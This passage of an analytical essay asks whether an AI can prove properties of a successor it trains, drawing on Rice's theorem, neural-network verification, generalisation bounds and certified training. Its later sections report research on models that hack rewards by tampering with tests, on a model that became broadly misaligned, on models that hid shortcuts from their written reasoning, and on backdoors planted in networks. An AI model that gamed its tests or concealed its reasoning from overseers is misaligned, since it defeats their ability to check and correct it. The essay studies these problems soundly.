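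Good records and living designers don't guarantee understanding either. Luu, in *Testing v. informal reasoning*, writes from experience that no human can understand a modern high-performance processor well enough to reason informally about whether it is correct. Luu thinks this has been true for decades, since designers introduced caching, which keeps copies of recently used data in fast memory, and speculative execution, which starts work that may turn out to be unnecessary. Engineers designed these processors, so choosing a system's design is not enough to understand it.

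The output of an optimising compiler is a more encouraging case. A programmer writes "multiply by 8", and the compiler may instead produce an instruction that shifts the number three binary places to the left, which has the same effect. No person chose that instruction, and hardly anyone will read it. With the CompCert compiler this does not matter, because its correctness proof covers every program it successfully compiles. A builder who chose only the process can therefore know a great deal about the product, if there is a theorem about the process.

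A similar theorem about training would need a standard of correct behaviour other than the training examples. In CompCert's theorem, the standard is the source program, which fixes what the machine code should do on every input for which the source has a defined meaning. Training examples give the right output only for the inputs they contain, and as kripken points out, they cannot determine what a network does with other inputs.

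The fitted curve shows that learning from data does not itself prevent proof. Logistic regression is a standard statistical method that estimates the probability of an outcome from a measurement x, using the formula

p(x) = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(x − μ)/s</sup>)

A computer finds the values of μ and s that best fit the data, much as training finds weights. Suppose that x is the number of hours students spend preparing for an exam, p(x) is the estimated chance of passing, and the fit gives μ = 20 and s = 4. Nobody chose these values. But p(x) rises with x whenever s is positive, and p(32) is about 0.953, so the model gives more than a 95% chance of passing to everyone who studies for at least 32 hours. That is a proof about infinitely many inputs, most of which never appeared in the data. (It concerns what the model predicts, and the students may still fail.)

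In a passage that kripken quotes, Guest and colleagues ask why we can't understand a network in the same way, since each of its units does much the same arithmetic as this formula. kripken replies that units together can do things that one unit can't. A single logistic regression can't tell which chess moves are legal, whereas a large enough network can approximate any reasonable function. The proof about the exam was easy because one can see how μ and s affect every prediction at once, and no one can see this for a billion weights whose effects depend on one another.

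Some learned models fall between these extremes because people can still read them. Flint discusses the work of Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, on algorithms that learn short lists of rules. One such list uses three conditions about age, sex and earlier offences to predict whether a person will be arrested within two years. Rudin argues that because any dataset is finite, many models will fit it almost equally well, and some are likely to be readable. If so, a developer could often have a readable model with little loss of accuracy. However, the models she proposes for image recognition still contain early layers that nobody can read.

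A hand-written chess program raises a different problem, because its programmers understand it but can't predict its moves. This was true of Deep Blue, which IBM's programmers built to play the world champion, Garry Kasparov. According to *Vingean reflection* (Yudkowsky, 2016), they reasoned about how the program searched through possible continuations and reached a justified but abstract belief that it would select moves towards winning and not towards losing. A predecessor that builds a successor more capable than itself must likewise approve the design without knowing what the successor will do. So the reply can't require the predecessor to foresee its successor's actions, but it does require general conclusions about them. Some of these can be easy to prove, such as that every move will be legal. It is much harder to establish that the program will win, and the programmers' belief about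 Deep Blue fell well short of a proof.

Code written by a trained model has the form of engineered code, even though its origin is learned. It has functions, names and comments, and the tools that analyse human code work on it equally well. Its comments may be wrong about why it works, as people's comments can be, but a proof does not rely on them. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, expects that once such code comes with proofs, programmers will stop reading it, just as they don't read the machine code that a compiler produces. The comparison holds only as far as the proved property covers what the programmers care about. Still, a predecessor that is itself an unreadable network may write a successor that can be proved to have certain properties.

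In the last case, a trained model runs inside a written program that limits what it can do. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes "shields", which provably keep a learning agent within stated safety constraints during training and in use. For the heater controller, a network could output "on" or "off" every minute, and the shield could be a few lines of written code that pass "on" to the heater only when the room is below 18 °C. The heater is then on only when the first controller would have it on, and a cold room stays cold while the heater is off, so the earlier proof still holds whatever the weights are. The proof does not show that the room will ever get warm, since the network may output "off" forever.

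This arrangement is attractive for properties that written code can enforce, but there may not be enough of them. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* lists scaling to larger systems, and producing correct and useful simplified models of the agent's surroundings, among the unsolved problems. Worden, who also wants an outer program with a veto, argues that for a language model this program would have to predict consequences in human society as well as in the physical world. Worden adds that people would have to write the model of the world used for these predictions as conventional software, because otherwise nobody could prove anything about it. If Worden is right, developers would have to write into the outer program much of the competence they had turned to training to get.

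### What the choice was for

The cases suggest that what matters is whether there is a practical way to argue from a system's structure to its behaviour. There is one for the fitted curve, even though it was fitted to data. Luu's processors were designed, but they lack an informal argument of this kind. The predecessor's choice of structure was only a means of getting such an argument.

People can't write a large program unless they divide it into parts with simple descriptions. Gradient descent doesn't require this, because it makes changes that lower the loss whether or not anyone can explain them. Flint infers that training will almost never produce a comprehensible network unless developers specifically aim for one, because nearly all possible networks are incomprehensible. This seems right about whole networks but too pessimistic about their parts. kripken cites research which found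 that networks trained on chess represent the board internally and often compute quantities that people also use, such as piece values.

Developers can also try to train networks that people can understand. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, describes language models trained so that most of their weights are zero. Small groups of units in these models do recognisable jobs and have few connections to trace. The sparser models were easier to interpret but less capable, and the researchers struggled to keep them interpretable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights.

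People need not be able to follow the argument. In *Competing with sampling*, the Alignment Research Center expects networks to contain mathematical structure far too complex for people to understand fully, and proposes to use it anyway. Its simple example is a network whose output depends on three independent conditions all holding. If each holds for one input in a thousand, anyone who knows the structure can multiply the frequencies and conclude that all three hold for one input in a billion. A million random tests would probably miss such an input. This reasoning gives an estimate, not a proof, but a machine could reason similarly about structure too complex for any person to grasp. An AI predecessor might therefore be able to prove things about a successor that its human developers do not understand, though the developers would then have to trust the predecessor's reasoning or check it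 with a program simple enough to trust.

Premise 2 can therefore be weaker than Steinhardt's "I get to choose". The predecessor only needs a way to obtain a successor for which it can find an argument with the resources it has, and it can do that without writing every part itself. A predecessor that trains its successor could rely on a theorem about everything its training process can produce, as CompCert's users rely on a theorem about their compiler's output, or it could look for the argument in the finished weights.

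## Whether Rice's theorem applies to a trained network

According to premise 1 of the designed-artifact reply, Rice's theorem limits only procedures that must be right about every program. This is as true of trained programs as of written ones. But some people think this doesn't help a developer who trains a system, because the developer must be prepared to check whatever program training produces.

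### The "arbitrary program" argument

In July 2022, a commenter in one of LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads* argued that no AI built by current methods can be aligned. The commenter described a trained model as "an uninterpreted pile of numbers" that represents some program. They took Rice's theorem to mean that nobody can prove a non-trivial fact about an arbitrary program, and concluded that no plan to train a system first and prove it safe afterwards can work. They also argued, much as rwallace does in *Design, Implement and Verify*, that developers have to aim at correctness from the start, which they said training does not do.

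Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) make a scholarly version of the first argument in *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*. They use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary AI model, whether its outputs meet a given non-trivial condition. Their conclusion is milder than the commenter's. They observe that developers can assemble infinitely many provably aligned systems from a finite set of operations already proved aligned, and they recommend building models with guarantees from the ground up, which is essentially the designed-artifact reply.

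The commenter's argument uses "arbitrary" in two ways. In Rice's theorem, a procedure for an arbitrary program must work for every program. A trained model is arbitrary only in the sense that nobody chose its details for a reason, which doesn't make it impossible to prove things about it. CSER's program for printing a harmless sentence would be just as easy to prove safe if someone had produced it by hitting keys at random. One contributor to *Design, Implement and Verify* observed that the same argument would rule out verifying that a program adds two numbers, since for some very convoluted programs nobody can tell whether they add, yet people verify ordinary adders without trouble.

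Another participant in the 2022 thread pointed out that the theorem allows proofs about particular programs. The commenter replied that such a proof is not useful here, because a developer needs a way to judge all the AIs a research programme might produce and reject those that fail. The commenter thought this "not usefully different" from judging all programs.

This rejoinder is better than the original argument, because a predecessor that trains its successor doesn't know in advance which program it will get. But it leaves out two points that the other participant raised. First, a given training process can produce only some programs, and Rice's theorem does not automatically apply to a smaller class. Its proof needs the class to contain programs that run any given computation and then misbehave. Second, the predecessor can use a sound checker that may return "don't know", and discard every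 system the checker does not approve.

Finally, the participant argued that Turing's proof fails if all the programs are shorter than the halting checker, because they may then be too short to contain it. This is correct but doesn't help much, because although a table of correct answers exists for any finite set of programs, there is no general method for filling it in.

### How often a sound checker rejects

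A sound checker is useful only if it approves enough of the trained candidates. Suppose the predecessor trains candidates independently until one passes. If the checker approves one in ten, this takes ten training runs on average, which may be feasible. If it approves one in a billion, the predecessor will in practice never get a successor.

Trying again is safe only because the checker is sound. Suppose instead that the predecessor uses an ordinary test that passes every safe candidate and 1% of unsafe ones, and that one candidate in 1,000 is safe. About 91% of the candidates that pass are then unsafe, so a predecessor that keeps training until one passes will probably end up with an unsafe one.

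Rice's theorem implies that a sound checker that always finishes, whatever program it is given, must reject infinitely many programs that have the property. If it rejected only finitely many, adding a list of them to the checker would make it complete, which the theorem rules out. But the theorem is compatible both with training never producing any of these programs and with training producing almost nothing else.

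The theorem would still apply to a more intelligent predecessor. Fox argues that intelligent machines are physical devices, and that known physics gives no reason to think a physical device could compute anything a Turing machine can't. But a more intelligent predecessor might lower the rejection rate by finding proofs that people and simpler checkers miss.

### Networks with bounded inputs

For many networks the question is decidable. A network of the simple kind described earlier performs a fixed list of operations on each input and stops. If its numbers have a fixed precision and its inputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many inputs, and a checker could in principle run the network on every one. If the specification can be tested on each input, that checker would be sound and complete.

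Limiting a program's inputs can make a very hard question about it easy. According to the Collatz conjecture, every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. No one has proved this for all numbers, but computers have confirmed it for all starting numbers up to 2<sup>71</sup>. A program that runs this process only on positive 64-bit starting numbers will therefore always reach 1, provided it has room for the larger numbers that come up on the way.

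Checking a language model by trying every input is impractical, though. If a model reads 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 50,000, it has about 10<sup>4,699</sup> possible inputs. Because that number is finite, computability theory doesn't rule out checking the model. The question is whether a checker can do much better than trying every input.

### The cost of checking a ReLU network

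Many networks are built from rectified linear units (ReLUs), which replace negative inputs with zero and leave other inputs unchanged. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied whether any input within given linear limits makes such a network produce an output that meets a given linear condition. If the condition describes a forbidden output, the answer "no" proves that no input within those limits produces it.

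The question is easy to answer once we know which ReLUs are on (passing their number through) and which are off (giving zero). The network is then a linear formula, and linear programming, a standard and efficient method, finds the answer. But there can be far too many on/off patterns to check one by one. Katz and colleagues worked with networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each had 300 ReLUs, which gives 2<sup>300</sup>, or about 2 × 10<sup>90</sup>, conceivable patterns.

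Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete. NP is the class of yes-or-no problems where every "yes" answer has evidence that a computer can check in polynomial time. Here the evidence can be an on/off pattern for which linear programming finds a suitable input. NP-complete problems are the hardest in NP, in that a polynomial-time method for any one of them would yield one for every problem in the class.

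The proof turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has a list of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and the question is whether some choice of true and false for A, B, C and so on satisfies every clause. Write 1 for true and 0 for false. Then 1 − x expresses "not x", and

1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

is 1 if at least one of the three parts of a clause is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these results for all the clauses, so its output can equal the number of clauses only if the puzzle has a solution. Values between 0 and 1 would spoil this, but a small extra piece excludes them. For a small positive ε, ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1) equals ε only when x is exactly 0 or exactly 1. Anyone with a fast and infallible checker for ReLU networks could therefore solve all such puzzles fast.

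Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, found and repaired gaps in the original proof. They also showed that the problem stays hard for very simple networks, such as those with one hidden layer and one output, or those whose weights and biases take only three values. If the number of ReLUs has a fixed limit, the problem takes only polynomial time, but it may still be impractical to solve. Even trying every on/off pattern counts as polynomial time under a fixed limit, and with a limit of 300 that might mean solving 2<sup>300</sup> linear programs.

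NP-completeness rules out a polynomial-time method only if P, the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, differs from NP. Most researchers expect that it does, but the question was still open in late November 2026.

### Worst cases and trained networks

NP-completeness, like Rice's theorem, concerns methods that must work for every case. The hard networks in the proof are built to encode logic problems, and trained networks may be easier to analyze.

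Reluplex, the program that Katz and colleagues wrote, guesses whether a particular ReLU is on or off only when it can't make progress otherwise, then works out what follows for the others, instead of going through the patterns one by one. They often found that once it had guessed about 10% of the ReLUs, the limits on the remaining numbers settled the rest. One property they checked was that when another aircraft is far away and much slower, the network's score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed threshold. (The network recommends the advice with the lowest score.) Reluplex proved this for 41 of the 45 aircraft networks and ran out of time on the other four. The 41 proofs took about 110 hours and 1.5 million guesses in total, far fewer than the 2<sup>300</sup> cases for even one network.

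Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, with safeguards against large errors, but Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this does not guarantee soundness. The networks were also tiny compared with a language model, with five inputs each.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) offer a partial explanation for results like this. Most conceivable on/off patterns never occur for any input. For networks with random weights, under some technical conditions, they proved a limit on the average number of patterns that occur in a given volume of input space. They also estimate that, over the whole space, a network with N ReLUs and d inputs has roughly N<sup>d</sup>/d! patterns, however many layers it has. For 300 ReLUs and five inputs, that is about 2 × 10<sup>10</sup>. To produce many more patterns, a typical ReLU would have to switch on and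 off repeatedly as the input changes, which requires very large or very well coordinated weights. Hanin and Rolnick think gradient descent has difficulty finding such weights. When they trained networks on images of handwritten digits, the number of patterns changed little, and it stayed comparably low in networks trained to memorise random data.

This is good evidence that the worst case is a poor guide to small trained networks, but it is hard to extend to large ones. The theorem depends on quantities that could grow during training, although the pattern counts did not grow in the experiments. More importantly, the estimate rises very steeply with the number of inputs, and once there are as many inputs as ReLUs the limit is 2<sup>N</sup> again. For the digit images, Hanin and Rolnick counted patterns only on two-dimensional slices through the space of possible images. Their results therefore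 don't show whether a network with thousands of inputs is easy to check. A network with many patterns isn't necessarily hard to check either, because one argument may cover a great many patterns at once.

### Transformers, memory and loops

Language models use the transformer architecture, which combines information from different positions in a text. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (2024), Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange studied transformer encoders, which read a whole sequence of symbols and then accept or reject it. They asked whether a procedure can determine, for every encoder, whether it accepts at least one sequence. Many verification problems involve a question of this kind. For example, to prove that an encoder accepts only messages in which every key is followed by a value, a checker has to establish that the encoder accepts no message that breaks this rule.

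The answer depends on the encoder's arithmetic and on the length of its inputs:

| Arithmetic | Input length | Can a procedure decide the question? |
|---|---|---|
| exact | unlimited | no |
| precision that grows with the logarithm of the input length | unlimited | no |
| any that a computer can carry out | limited | yes, but the problem is at least NP-hard in general |
| a fixed number of bits | unlimited | yes, but the problem is NEXPTIME-hard in general |

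The question can be undecidable even though an encoder always finishes reading its input, because there is no limit on how long inputs can be. An input can be a complete record of a given computation, and an encoder can check that each step follows from the one before. If the encoder accepts only a correct record of that computation halting, then deciding whether it accepts any input means deciding whether the computation halts. Sälzer and colleagues use a tiling puzzle in their proof, with an encoder that checks whether neighbouring tiles match.

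Fixed precision blocks this construction. With b bits, an encoder can represent only 2<sup>b</sup> different numbers, so the numbers that mark positions in the text must eventually repeat, which has much the same effect as a limit on length. This result is more realistic because real networks have fixed precision. But NEXPTIME-hard problems are extremely hard in the worst case. For some, even the evidence for a "yes" may be exponentially long. It has been proved that no polynomial-time method solves them all, even if P equals NP.

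Sälzer and colleagues point out that their undecidability result does not rule out incomplete methods. All the methods they found for verifying transformers were incomplete, so the hardness results do not directly apply to those methods.

Unlike an encoder, a chatbot works in a loop, adding one token at a time and reading the lengthened text. Suppose it always adds the most likely token and sees only a fixed number of recent tokens. Its next step depends only on those tokens, and there are finitely many combinations of them, so it must eventually stop or start repeating itself. A checker could in principle follow it until one of these happens.

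If a written program gives a model unlimited external memory and keeps calling the model until it outputs a stop signal, even a small network can act as the control unit of a Turing machine. The combined systems can carry out any computation, so Rice's theorem applies to them as a class. The blog post *The hard problem of hard alignment* applies the two-line construction to language models, with advocating violence as the unsafe act. Its proof is valid for models that can simulate a Turing machine for as long as it takes, which a model with a fixed context window and no external memory can't do.

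Real computers have finite memory, so even these systems are technically decidable. But one gigabyte of memory has 2<sup>8,000,000,000</sup> possible states, far too many to search exhaustively. Even with unlimited memory, only the general question is undecidable, and the written program around the model may still guarantee some properties, as the heater's shield did.

### Agarwal's trilemma

Agarwal combines two theorems to argue that no checker can be sound, complete and tractable at once. One of them, that a sound and complete checker can't be tractable, holds only for checkers that must handle every network in a broad class. For ReLU networks it follows from NP-completeness, assuming P and NP differ, and for Turing-complete systems it follows from Rice's theorem.

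The other theorem, which Agarwal calls a statistical barrier, is that a sound and tractable checker can't be complete. A checker that runs in polynomial time can try only a limited number of inputs, and for any such set there are two systems that behave identically on it although only one is aligned. Agarwal infers that the checker must give both the same verdict. This follows if the checker can only query the system, but Agarwal's definitions give it the system itself as input and measure the checker's running time against the number of weights. A checker that reads the weights can distinguish two such systems, as it can in Agarwal's example with the single number θ. So the theorem is a good argument against relying on tests alone, but it is false as a claim about all checkers.

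Agarwal also claims that the statistical barrier would remain even if P equalled NP. The ReLU problem is a counterexample. It covers infinitely many real-valued inputs within the limits, and no finite set of test results could settle it. But it is in NP, so if P equalled NP, a polynomial-time checker could solve it for every network by reading the weights.

Agarwal supports the trilemma with an experiment on a trained network with two inputs and 32 ReLUs. The intended property was that the output is at least 0.5 whenever both inputs are between 0.5 and 1. A sound method that calculates the range of values each layer can produce certified the property on a box covering 49% of this region but was inconclusive for boxes covering 64% or more. Agarwal interprets the shortfall as the gap that the statistical theorem predicts.

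But this method reads the weights without querying the network, and the part it certified contains infinitely many inputs. It may have failed on larger boxes because its ranges were too rough, or because the property is false for this network, which reached 95% accuracy on a grid of points. A more exact method could determine whether the property holds. Each ReLU switches on or off along a straight line in the plane of the two inputs, and 32 lines divide a plane into at most 529 pieces. The network is linear on each piece, so its lowest output on the part of a piece inside the region occurs at a corner of that part. A computer could quickly check all the corners and either prove the property or find an input that violates it.

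### Networks that hide their behaviour

The hard cases so far are contrived, and an honest developer would have no reason to build them. But cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that a malicious trainer can hide behaviour in some kinds of network so that no efficient inspection will reveal it. This is a serious problem for anyone who receives a finished network from a stranger.

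It matters less to a predecessor that runs the training itself, because it knows that it hid nothing on purpose. The results don't settle whether ordinary training ever hides behaviour by accident. But if a tampered network looks exactly like a clean one, a sound and efficient checker that sees only the weights has to reject both, so honest trainers may be rejected more often. An honest trainer could respond by choosing a different kind of network, or by giving the checker more than the weights, such as a verifiable record of the training.

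## What can be guaranteed by the choice of training procedure

A record of the training would show how a network's weights came about, which is different from showing what the network does. But a predecessor that trains its successor chooses the training procedure, which is much easier to describe than billions of weights. The predecessor could try to prove something about the procedure and rely on that proof, as CompCert's users rely on a proof about their compiler.

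### Correct code, a faithful run and good behaviour

Someone who offers a guarantee about training may mean any of three things:

- The training code is correct, so it computes the gradients and takes the steps that its description prescribes.
- The run was faithful, so the weights really came from that code, the stated data and the stated starting point.
- The resulting network behaves in some specified way.

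Correct training code is a realistic goal, because it is ordinary software and calculus specifies exactly what the gradients should be, although a proof also has to allow for rounding. Anyone with the code, the data and the starting point can check that a run was faithful by repeating it and comparing the weights. The additions must happen in the same order, because rounding can make (a + b) + c differ slightly from a + (b + c). Repeating a whole run takes as much computation as the original, so a checker may prefer to repeat parts of it. If the trainer saved the weights after each of 100 stretches and tampered with one stretch, a checker who repeats 20 of them at random has a 20% chance of catching it.

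Neither assurance covers how the trained system behaves. Suppose a developer wants a network that adds 4 to its input. The network computes wx + b, where w and b are adjustable, and the only training example pairs the input 2 with the output 6. Starting from w = 1 and b = 0, gradient descent with small steps converges to w = 2.6 and b = 0.8. These values fit the example exactly, but for the input 10 the network outputs 26.8 instead of 14. The code has no bug, and a complete record of the run would show no fault in it. A second example would be enough to correct this network, because two points determine a straight line, but a large network can usually fit its examples in many different ways.

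In principle, the code, the data and the starting point determine the weights, and the weights determine the output for every input. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, stress that researchers can record every weight and gradient during training. They think the obstacle to a theory is complexity. A predecessor has all the information it needs, but it has no way to predict the behaviour from the procedure that takes less work than running the training and studying the result.

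### Bounds on the average error

Statistical learning theory offers a partial shortcut, which limits how often a trained program will be wrong on new inputs. Suppose that training can produce any program in a finite set H, and that the n training examples come independently from one source. Let δ be the risk we accept of having drawn a misleading set of examples. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every program in H satisfies

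true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

Here |H| is the number of programs in H. A program's training error is the fraction of training examples it gets wrong, and its true error is the probability that it gets wrong a new example from the same source.

The proof has two steps, which the course notes *finite classes* also use. First, Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent draws is likely to stray from its expected value. For a single program fixed in advance, it implies that the chance of the true error exceeding the training error by more than ε is at most e<sup>−2nε²</sup>. Second, the chance that this happens for at least one of the |H| programs is at most |H| times that limit. Setting |H|e<sup>−2nε²</sup> equal to δ and solving for ε gives the square root in the bound.

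A network with one million weights of 8 bits each can take 2<sup>8,000,000</sup> forms, so ln|H| is about 5.5 million. If δ is 0.01, ln(1/δ) adds less than 5. With a million training examples, the square root is about 1.67, so the upper bound on the error rate is 167%, which is uninformative. With a billion examples, it is about 0.053, so a network with no training errors is wrong on at most about 5.3% of new examples.

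This calculation includes a penalty for every program that the weights could encode, including the vast majority that training would never find. Compression bounds avoid much of that penalty. Before seeing the data, we fix a way of writing programs as strings of bits, such that no program's string is the beginning of another's. We then divide the risk δ unequally, giving a program with an L-bit description a share of 2<sup>−L</sup>. This replaces ln|H| with L ln 2. If the million-weight network compresses to 100,000 bits, a million examples limit the gap between true and training error to about 19 percentage points. Such bounds belong to the PAC-Bayes family (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct").

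For a long time, bounds of this kind were too loose to be informative for realistic neural networks. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification* (2025) starts its account of informative bounds with a 2017 result by Dziugaite and Roy. *Escaping Parameter Space* (2026) gives bounds for standard image classifiers without modifying them. The error is at most 12.4% on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, and at most 44.6% on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes.

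In *Requential Coding*, Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026) found much shorter descriptions of language models than earlier methods had. They train a student model on text that it generates itself. At each step the student produces candidate batches, and a teacher model, which learns from real data, selects one. Anyone with the student's starting weights and the same random number generator can reproduce the candidates, so the description only needs to list the selections. Each selection takes few bits to record when teacher and student nearly agree, however many weights the models have.

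With 20 training tokens per weight, the description comes to roughly one bit per weight, and less in larger models, so the bound tightens as models grow. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) had already derived bounds that improve with size, using a cruder form of compression. The new bound covers the student but not the model it imitates, and it is still loose. At one bit per weight and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the formula permits a loss on new text at least 0.64 above the training loss. A model with a gap of 0.64 would give the correct next token about half the probability it gave in training, on a geometric average.

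*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) bounds something closer to useful behaviour, namely how often a model with 4 billion weights solves problems in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. The model was trained further by reinforcement learning that rewarded answers passing an automatic test. Zhu and colleagues take the original model as given, so the description only has to cover what this further training changed. They trained a teacher without restrictions, had a student imitate it by adjusting very few numbers, and rounded those numbers to five levels. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 points above the original model's and 6 to 11 points below the student's measured accuracy. *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges* (2026) applies related bounds to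 language models that grade answers.

Zhu and colleagues point out that a bound like theirs depends on the finished model's score and description length, not on the procedure that produced it, so they could train the teacher however they liked. A predecessor therefore gets no guarantee from choosing a good procedure. It has to run the training, measure the error and compress the result before it knows the value of the bound. The procedure does enter into Qiu and colleagues' description, but the length of that description is also unknown until the run is over.

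By then an ordinary test is often better. When one finished program is tested on fresh examples, |H| is 1, so with δ = 0.05, 10,000 examples are enough to bound the true error at 1.2 percentage points above the test error, whatever the size of the network. Zhu and colleagues similarly observe that the bound needs no description-length term for labelled examples from a new source if nobody used them to choose the model.

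Both bounds and tests concern the average error on one source of inputs, so they don't rule out a successor that fails rarely or under new conditions. Suppose a trained network controls the heater, and its examples come from a winter in which one reading in 1,000 was 22 °C or above. If the network wrongly turns the heater on at all those readings and is right about the rest, its true error is 0.1%. A guarantee of at most 5% error would be correct for this network, even though it would be wrong every minute on a hot summer afternoon.

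Guaranteeing a very low error rate also takes many examples. By the formula, a guarantee of at most one error in a million for the million-weight network takes about 3 × 10<sup>18</sup> examples. A sharper bound for programs with no training errors, (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / n, reduces this to about 5.5 trillion. A fresh test takes far fewer, about 3 million examples with no errors for 95% confidence. But at that error rate, a successor that takes a billion actions could still make a thousand mistakes, and one might be enough to cause a disaster.

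### Certified training

Certified training is designed to make a property hold for every input in some region. It lowers an upper bound on the loss that any input near a training example could produce, whereas ordinary training lowers the loss at the example itself.

For the network that should add 4, we might ask for an output close to 6 whenever the input is within 0.1 of 2. The largest loss over these inputs is

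(|2w + b − 6| + 0.1|w|)²

The network that gradient descent found, 2.6x + 0.8, has a worst-case loss of about 0.068, and the intended network, x + 4, has a worst-case loss of 0.01. The minimum worst-case loss is zero, at w = 0 and b = 6, where the network outputs 6 for every input. This network is perfectly stable near the training example but useless for adding 4. With more examples, the ordinary part of the loss would rule it out, but the case shows that stability and correctness are different properties.

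Calculating the exact worst case for a large ReLU network requires solving the NP-complete problem that Katz and colleagues studied. Trainers therefore use a bound on the worst case that takes less computation. They usually get it from bound propagation, which computes a range of possible values for each layer. *BernBRS* (2026) does this for image classifiers, with a box of possible pixel values around each training image. In one version, the box starts at a tenth of its target size. After each pass through the data, it grows by a quarter if the network is certifiably right on at least 80% of a sample of 2,000 images, and shrinks by a fifth if not. Choosing a target size therefore doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

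The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and for which a checker also establishes that no change up to size ε would alter the classification. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) reports best results of 95.7% for handwritten digits with ε = 0.3 and 78.1% for CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.141. The leading CIFAR-10 networks of this type had an ordinary accuracy of roughly 88%, so they classified about a tenth of the images correctly but without a certificate. The permitted changes are small. On a scale from 0 to 1, ε = 0.141 allows a change of 0.141 in one colour value, or of about 0.0025 in all 3,072 values at once.

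Those results rely on checkers that nobody has proved correct. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier* presents one that has a proof, and reports 95.4% on the digits with simpler networks. On CIFAR-10, its network's ordinary accuracy was only 57.7%, and the paper suggests that networks of this simple kind may be unable to be both accurate and stable on such a task.

Certified training often somewhat reduces a network's performance when there are no disturbances. *Support is All You Need for Certified VAE Training* (2025) found this for variational autoencoders, which compress and reconstruct data. On one task, with disturbances of up to 25%, the guaranteed performance was 13.88 decibels with certified training, compared with −2.35 decibels for a network trained in another way. Performance without disturbances was slightly worse, as in earlier work on other networks.

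All these guarantees come from checking finished networks. Certified training makes the checks succeed more often, so a predecessor with a sound checker would need fewer training runs to get a successor that passes. But so far the method has worked for modest properties of fairly small networks. A network can also give the same wrong answer to every input in a region, and it is unclear which region would capture what people want from a successor that holds conversations or writes software.

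### How far a recipe fixes the outcome

Most training recipes choose the initial weights and the order of the examples at random, using a random number generator that starts from a number called the seed. If the adding network starts from w = 0 and b = 0, it converges to 2.4x + 1.2, which also fits the training example but turns 10 into 25.2, where the earlier network gave 26.8. A predecessor can fix the seed and get the same network every time, but before seeing the results it has no reason to prefer one seed to another.

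Even the certificates vary between training runs. *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates* (2025) repeats some experiments with ten seeds to show how much the guaranteed error depends on the initial weights and the order of the examples. *Steering RL Training* describes the variability of reinforcement learning outcomes as widely acknowledged.

A developer also needs to know what a model will learn besides the behaviour that training rewards. Much of the recent evidence concerns reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task, for example by tampering with the test. *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, contrasts two experiments. In 2025, Owain Evans and colleagues trained a well-behaved model to write insecure code, and it became immoral in general, recommending theft and violence as ways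 to make money. In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic trained a version of Claude on the worst reward-hackable tasks they could find. It cheated freely on graded tasks, but elsewhere it behaved no worse than the ordinary model, unless it was told in a prompt that it would be graded.

Other replications also had mixed results. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports that two open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, reliably learned to cheat on coding tasks, but this habit carried over only partly to other settings. GPT-OSS usually announced that it would cheat, while Kimi didn't. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* describes applying a published training recipe to open models, which consistently produced reward hacking but produced other misbehaviour inconsistently. When training included a common penalty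 for drifting from the original model, the model still cheated, but its written reasoning described an honest attempt. In these experiments, developers could predict the rewarded behaviour fairly well but its side effects only poorly.

Google came across such a side effect when a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly covered a model's written reasoning during a training run, as Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Terms related to cheating became 61% less common, but features of the solutions that suggest cheating became 26% more common. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If those features fairly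 measure how often the model took shortcuts, the two increases together mean that unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common.

In a comparable run where the penalty no longer covered the reasoning, the model mentioned cheating about as often at the end as at the beginning. The penalty therefore probably caused the change, although the comparison involves only two runs.

An attempt to prove the training code correct might have caught Google's mistake if the specification had required that the penalty not depend on the reasoning. But somebody would first have had to know that this requirement was needed. Another developer might penalise the reasoning on purpose to try to reduce cheating. The code could then be correct and the run could follow it exactly, and the model might still learn to take shortcuts without mentioning them in its reasoning.

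### Theories of what training yields

A good enough theory of training would let a predecessor foresee such effects before running anything. Simon and colleagues argue that a theory is emerging, which they call learning mechanics by analogy with physics. Researchers can already solve the training of some simplified networks exactly. For example, networks without any nonlinear steps tend to learn the strongest patterns in the data first. In realistic networks, researchers have found regularities like these:

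| Quantity | Regularity | How well researchers understand it |
|---|---|---|
| loss on new data | falls as a power of computation, data and network size | no general way to predict the exponents in advance |
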